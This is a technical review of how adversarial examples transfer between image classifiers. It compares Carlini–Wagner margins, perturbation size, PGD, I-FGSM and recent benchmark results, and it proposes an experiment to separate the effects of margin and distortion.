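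Another resizing test completely reverses the order. The surrogate and the victim were both BSnets, trained on different photographs. At about 48 decibels, I-FGSM transferred 53.0% of the time, DI²-FGSM 49.2% and MI-FGSM 48.6%. Interpolation gives 45% for PGD and 35% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. Li and colleagues say that in their tests between architectures, the Carlini–Wagner attack always needed less distortion than the others for a similar transfer rate. This was not the case for this pair, and they don't explain why.

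Transfer stayed low in two other cases even with a higher κ. When BC+net was the surrogate and BSnet the victim, raising κ in the resizing task increased transfer only from 0–2% to around 20% within the acceptable PSNR, which Li and colleagues attribute to a nearly vanishing gradient. When the victim differed in both architecture and training photographs, the transfer rate at κ = 400 was 17.0% to 40.0%, depending on the attack. Under the same mismatch, attacks in the median filtering task transferred much better, at rates of 78.0% to 85.6% with κ = 100.

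Momentum usually made little difference to transfer. Li and colleagues set μ to 0.2, so each earlier gradient faded quickly, and they suspect the steps were so small that successive gradients pointed almost the same way anyway. The one large gap was in a noise-detection test at κ = 30, where attacks transferred 72.8% of the time with momentum (MI-FGSM) and 54.4% without it (I-FGSM), at nearly equal PSNR.

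### Separating margin from distortion

Three of the forensics results can partly separate the two explanations. The first is for the Carlini–Wagner attack at one κ. The second is for I-FGSM at the same κ, which has a similar required margin but more distortion. The third is for Carlini–Wagner at a higher κ, which has roughly the same distortion as I-FGSM but a larger margin. Comparing the first two results shows the effect of extra distortion, and comparing the last two shows the effect of extra margin.

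For the median filter and the first pair of networks, the three rates are 50.6%, 71.0% and 91.2%. Distortion and margin each seem to contribute about 20 percentage points. The table gives eight such comparisons with PSNRs that match to within one decibel, each for a different combination of task and networks. An asterisk marks a victim with the same architecture as the surrogate but different training photographs.

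| Task and networks | Carlini–Wagner, lower κ | I-FGSM, same κ | Carlini–Wagner, higher κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filter, VGGnet → BSnet | 50.6% (κ = 12, 54.6 dB) | 71.0% (κ = 12, 47.9 dB) | 91.2% (κ = 13, 48.1 dB) |
| Median filter, BSnet → BC+net | 74.0% (κ = 80, 47.8 dB) | 77.8% (κ = 80, 45.1 dB) | 83.6% (κ = 100, 45.2 dB) |
| Median filter, BSnet → BSnet* | 82.0% (κ = 80, 47.8 dB) | 88.0% (κ = 80, 45.1 dB) | 95.0% (κ = 100, 45.2 dB) |
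| Noise, VGGnet → BSnet | 52.0% (κ = 15, 53.8 dB) | 79.4% (κ = 15, 49.4 dB) | 79.9% (κ = 20, 49.5 dB) |
| Noise, BSnet → BSnet* | 12.2% (κ = 20, 54.4 dB) | 13.8% (κ = 20, 49.7 dB) | 78.0% (κ = 30, 49.4 dB) |
| Resizing, VGGnet → BSnet | 40.4% (κ = 17, 36.8 dB) | 25.0% (κ = 17, 33.3 dB) | 53.6% (κ = 18, 34.3 dB) |
| Resizing, VGGnet → VGGnet* | 30.0% (κ = 13.5, 50.2 dB) | 42.6% (κ = 13.5, 45.1 dB) | 65.2% (κ = 14.5, 45.7 dB) |
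| Resizing, BSnet → BSnet* | 23.8% (κ = 30, 52.5 dB) | 53.0% (κ = 30, 48.0 dB) | 32.8% (κ = 40, 48.9 dB) |

At similar distortion, the larger margin goes with better transfer in six of the eight rows, no change in one and worse transfer in one. This is evidence against the view that κ works only by enlarging the perturbation, though neither margin nor distortion alone explains all eight rows. In the noise test between two BSnets, more distortion at the same κ adds almost nothing, while a larger margin at the same distortion adds 64 points. For the same networks at κ = 30 and 40, the larger margin adds 41 points. In the noise test from VGGnet to BSnet, distortion accounts for the whole gain. Extra distortion lowers transfer in the resizing test from VGGnet to BSnet, and extra margin lowers it in the resizing test between two BSnets.

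This comparison isn't conclusive, because the attack changes along with the quantity being studied. I-FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount at each step, while the Carlini–Wagner attack can concentrate its distortion on the pixels that most affect the surrogate's output. Two perturbations with the same PSNR can therefore point in very different directions. The κ for I-FGSM is also a minimum, so its actual margin may be somewhat higher.

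### Rankings that fix κ at 0

Many comparisons leave κ at its default value of 0. *TREND* shows how much this matters by comparing the Carlini–Wagner attack at κ = 0 and κ = 30 with PGD at the full L∞ limit of 8/255. For each architecture, ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights served in turn as surrogate and victim. Separate sets of networks were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and Adam. Any wrong label counts as transfer, and the numbers in brackets are average L2 norms on CIFAR-10.

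| Architecture and training | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 0 | Carlini–Wagner, κ = 30 | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 3.9% (0.18) | 82.9% (0.99) | 89.9% (1.41) |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 3.1% (0.14) | 25.1% (0.27) | 98.2% (1.43) |
| VGG-11, SGD | 6.3% (0.30) | 95.1% (1.19) | 58.6% (1.57) |
| VGG-11, Adam | 1.9% (0.23) | 5.9% (0.37) | 51.8% (1.45) |

(For VGG-11 with SGD at κ = 30, the paper lists more transferred images than generated ones. The two counts are evidently swapped, since exchanging them gives the printed rate.)

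On ResNet-18, PGD's perturbations are eight times as large as those made with κ = 0, a difference of 18 decibels. PGD seems vastly better at these settings, but the ranking mostly reflects the size of the perturbations. DeepFool, which, like attacks with κ = 0, stops at the first wrong label, transferred only 5.5% of its examples between the SGD-trained ResNets.

At κ = 30, the ranking of the attacks depends on the network. The Carlini–Wagner attack beats PGD by more than 36 points on the SGD-trained VGG-11, with a smaller L2 norm. However, most of its examples would presumably exceed PGD's L∞ limit, because their largest pixel change averages 0.129, about four times that limit.

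The two ResNet rows also show that attacks with equal κ can differ in strength. Reaching a threshold of 30 takes a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.99 on the SGD-trained networks and only 0.27 on the Adam-trained ones, and the transfer rates differ by nearly 58 points. In *TREND*'s tests between the two groups, examples made on SGD-trained ResNets fooled Adam-trained victims 88.3% of the time, but only 14.9% transferred in the opposite direction. The paper attributes this to the optimisers and recommends mixing the two kinds of network in a defensive ensemble.

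The asymmetry under the Carlini–Wagner attack probably comes from κ, which allowed much larger perturbations on one set of surrogates. With PGD at a fixed budget, 91.6% of the examples from SGD-trained ResNets fooled Adam-trained ones, and 95.3% transferred in the opposite direction. On VGG-11, the gap in transfer rates between the two directions is 81 percentage points with κ = 30 and 13 with PGD.

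Larger logits in the Adam-trained networks would explain why the margins were so easy to reach. They could also explain why PGD fooled the Adam-trained VGG-11 surrogates on an average of 3,288 images, while the Carlini–Wagner attack fooled them on more than 8,200. Large logits would make the gradient of PGD's cross-entropy loss vanish, but not the gradient of the Carlini–Wagner hinge loss. *TREND* doesn't report logit sizes, so this explanation is a guess.

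Tests on boundary examples can also understate transfer in general. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, used a method that follows the surrogate's decision boundary and returns examples very close to it. They made 100,000 examples from 1,000 MNIST digits and tried them on 100 networks that differed from the surrogate only in their random starting weights. On average, 8% of attempts changed the victim's label, and 2% gave the same wrong class as on the surrogate. The CIFAR-10 figures were 36% and 23%.

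Katzir and Elovici conclude that transfer is of little use to an attacker who can't risk a failure, because nobody can predict which example will transfer. Their results support this for examples with almost no margin, where a small shift in the victim's boundary decides whether the example transfers. They didn't test larger margins. In Carlini and Wagner's sweep of κ, also on MNIST with two networks of one architecture, nearly every example transferred once κ reached 20.

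The cloud study's low ranking of the Carlini–Wagner attack, also at κ = 0, likewise understates what the method can do.

### Equal budget and the choice of norm

Petrov and Hospedales (2019), in *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, object to the usual practice of testing each attack at only one or a few settings. Comparing attacks at a few matched distortion levels is also hard, because the ranges of distortion they produce may not overlap. On one sample picture, DeepFool settled at a mean squared change of 0.0000119, while the first adversarial example from an iterative gradient attack had a change about 90 times as large.

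Their solution was to run every attack at a strong setting and then cut the finished perturbation down to a common L∞ range. They used FGSM with ε = 100 brightness levels, I-FGSM with 100 steps of one level, and the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 50. After cutting, they rounded every pixel to a whole level. The test images were 496 ImageNet photographs that five classifiers all recognised with at least 98% confidence. The table gives each attack's average share of wrong labels for the surrogate whose examples they illustrate.

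| L∞ range, in brightness levels | FGSM | I-FGSM | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49% | 48% | 48% |
| 20 | 63% | 70% | 62% |
| 30 | 71% | 81% | 71% |
| 50 | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| 70 | 90% | 89% | 88% |

At an equal L∞ range, the Carlini–Wagner attack with κ = 50 does no better on average than a single FGSM step. The averages include the surrogate itself, so they are not pure transfer rates, but they do not show the large lead that Carlini–Wagner had at equal PSNR in most of the forensics tests.

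Clipping the perturbation afterwards, however, puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a disadvantage. For FGSM, clipping a step of 100 levels to 10 gives the same picture as running FGSM with ε = 10. The Carlini–Wagner attack balances large changes to some pixels against small changes to others, and clipping the large ones upsets that balance. A picture that had a margin of 50 may be left with a far smaller margin, or none. The experiment therefore compares what remains of each attack after clipping, whereas an attacker who knew the limit in advance would optimise within it.

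Petrov and Hospedales recognise that the L∞ norm is a poor guide to what people see, since it is the same whether one pixel changes by 100 levels or every pixel does. They also sorted the results by structural similarity (SSIM), which follows human judgement more closely, and found consistent results. The choice of measure mattered little for these three attacks, which all spread changes across the image.

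The choice of norm matters more for an attack that concentrates its changes. The elastic-net attack (EAD), by Chen, Sharma and colleagues, adds an L1 penalty to the Carlini–Wagner objective, which favours changing a few pixels by a lot and leaving most alone. EAD therefore looks better when researchers match attacks by L1 norm and worse when they match by L∞ norm. Sharma and Chen made this point in 2017 with a version of the best-known hardened MNIST network, which Mądry's group had invited others to attack within an L∞ limit of 0.3. They reported that, without this limit, EAD produced transferable examples that looked little changed despite their high L∞ norm.

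The ranking can also change with the size of the budget. An appendix to *TREND* plots the number of transferred images at 20 values of ε for several pairs of surrogate and victim. The curves cross, so the pair with the most transfer at a small ε may not have the most at a larger one. Each curve rises quickly and then flattens, and four measurements are enough to fit it fairly well. A researcher can therefore replace a single-budget comparison with a curve by measuring transfer at only a few more budgets.

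### The 2026 benchmark

Current comparisons fix the budget. The benchmark that Wang and colleagues published in 2026 limits every attack to an L∞ distortion of 16/255, with 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. The standard surrogate is ResNet-50, and the victims include four vision transformers and five defended systems. The benchmark reports only the success rate. It does not vary κ in any comparison or include the Carlini–Wagner attack.

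Neither a large perturbation nor success on the surrogate is enough for transfer. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full 16 levels, so its L2 norm is close to the maximum that the limit allows. It fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 49.2% of the pictures and VGG-16 on 54.6%. I-FGSM, which is more refined and distorts the pictures less, fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6%, presumably with much larger margins, but transferred less well, fooling VGG-16 on only 36.5%.

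But OPS, which computes gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the picture, reached 98.8% on VGG-16 within the same limit. The L2 norm of its perturbation can't be much above FGSM's, so the 44-point difference must come mostly from the direction of the change. Two attacks with equal margins and equal distortion could still differ for this reason.

The benchmark varies the loss, though many of the alternative losses act on a network's internal features. One untargeted method rescales the probabilities of the wrong classes and divides the logits by a temperature, which works somewhat like a soft threshold. It averaged 36.5%, slightly below the 38.3% of MI-FGSM with standard cross-entropy. The attacks run for ten steps, so differences in the gradient late in the run have little time to affect the result.

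The targeted comparison includes the logit loss and competing losses. Wang and colleagues include the surrogate in their averages, but this table gives the surrogate its own column, and the last column is the average over the other 12 models.

| Targeted method | On ResNet-50 | On VGG-16 | Other 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Po+Trip | 100.0% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Logit loss | 57.2% | 22.8% | 11.2% |
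| Logit margin calibration | 56.5% | 21.9% | 11.0% |
| FFT (tunes internal features) | 97.3% | 11.5% | 6.3% |
| CFM (mixes in clean features) | 99.1% | 54.2% | 32.4% |

The printed averages look fairly close, at 11.6% for Po+Trip and 14.8% for the logit loss. When the surrogate is excluded from the averages, the logit loss transfers more than twice as well. According to the paper's commentary, Po+Trip and FFT improve on the logit-based losses, but the paper's figures show the reverse.

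The logit loss also fails on the surrogate for more than 40% of the pictures, although it always succeeded on ResNet-50 in the original 300-step study. Different ResNet-50 weights might contribute, but they can't fully explain the failures if Po+Trip always succeeded on the same network. The two methods therefore reached different levels of confidence with the same budget. Without their margins, a reader can't tell how much of the difference in transfer comes from the loss and how much from unfinished attacks.

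To make comparisons fairer, Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within the same category, saving adversarial examples as ordinary image files before testing them, and reporting how much computation each attack uses. Attacks that take the same number of steps may not have equal budgets, since one that averages gradients over 20 copies of a picture does far more work in ten steps than I-FGSM does. Wang and colleagues also found that several recent methods did worse than older ones that the recent papers had not included as baselines.

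### Varying margin and distortion independently

None of these comparisons varies the margin and the distortion separately with the same attack. Doing so would require trying to make one adversarial example from each picture at every combination of several margins and several L2 norms.

A small change to an ordinary attack would let it target both a chosen margin m on the surrogate and a chosen perturbation norm r. The attacker would minimise the squared difference between the surrogate's margin and m, and rescale the perturbation to length r after every step. Unlike a hinge, this loss also pushes the margin down when it is too high. Running the attack from several random starting points would show whether transfer depends on which of the many possible perturbations the search finds.

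Suppose the grid has margins of 5, 10 and 20 and norms of 4, 8 and 16. If transfer rises with the margin at every norm, a larger margin helps even when the perturbation does not grow. If transfer rises only with the norm, raising κ helps only by increasing distortion. The margin may also matter up to some level and distortion beyond it, which would fit both the forensics results and the flat curve on the cloud services.

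The surrogates should include at least one current convolutional network and one vision transformer, and the victims should include both types. Because logit scales differ between models, the experimenter should set m as a multiple of the surrogate's median margin on unaltered images. A fixed L∞ limit across the grid would prevent a few extreme pixels from affecting the result, and a second grid could vary that limit while keeping the L2 norm constant.

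The experiment needs two controls. The first is random noise at each norm, generated without a surrogate, to measure how often the victim fails merely because the image is degraded. The second is a repeat of the grid with more than one rule for choosing directions, for example with and without random resizing, because direction strongly affected transfer in the benchmark.

Some cells will be impossible to fill, because a small perturbation cannot produce a large margin on every picture. Comparing each cell's successes would then favour the difficult cells, which would contain only the easiest pictures. The experimenter should therefore compare neighbouring cells on the pictures that reached both, and report how many dropped out. With 1,000 such pictures, the standard error of a transfer rate near 50% is about 1.6 percentage points. The experimenter should save the images with rounded pixel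 values before measuring the final margin, norm and transfer rate. They should also record the victim model's margin along with its label, because the margin would show progress toward the boundary even where no example transfers.
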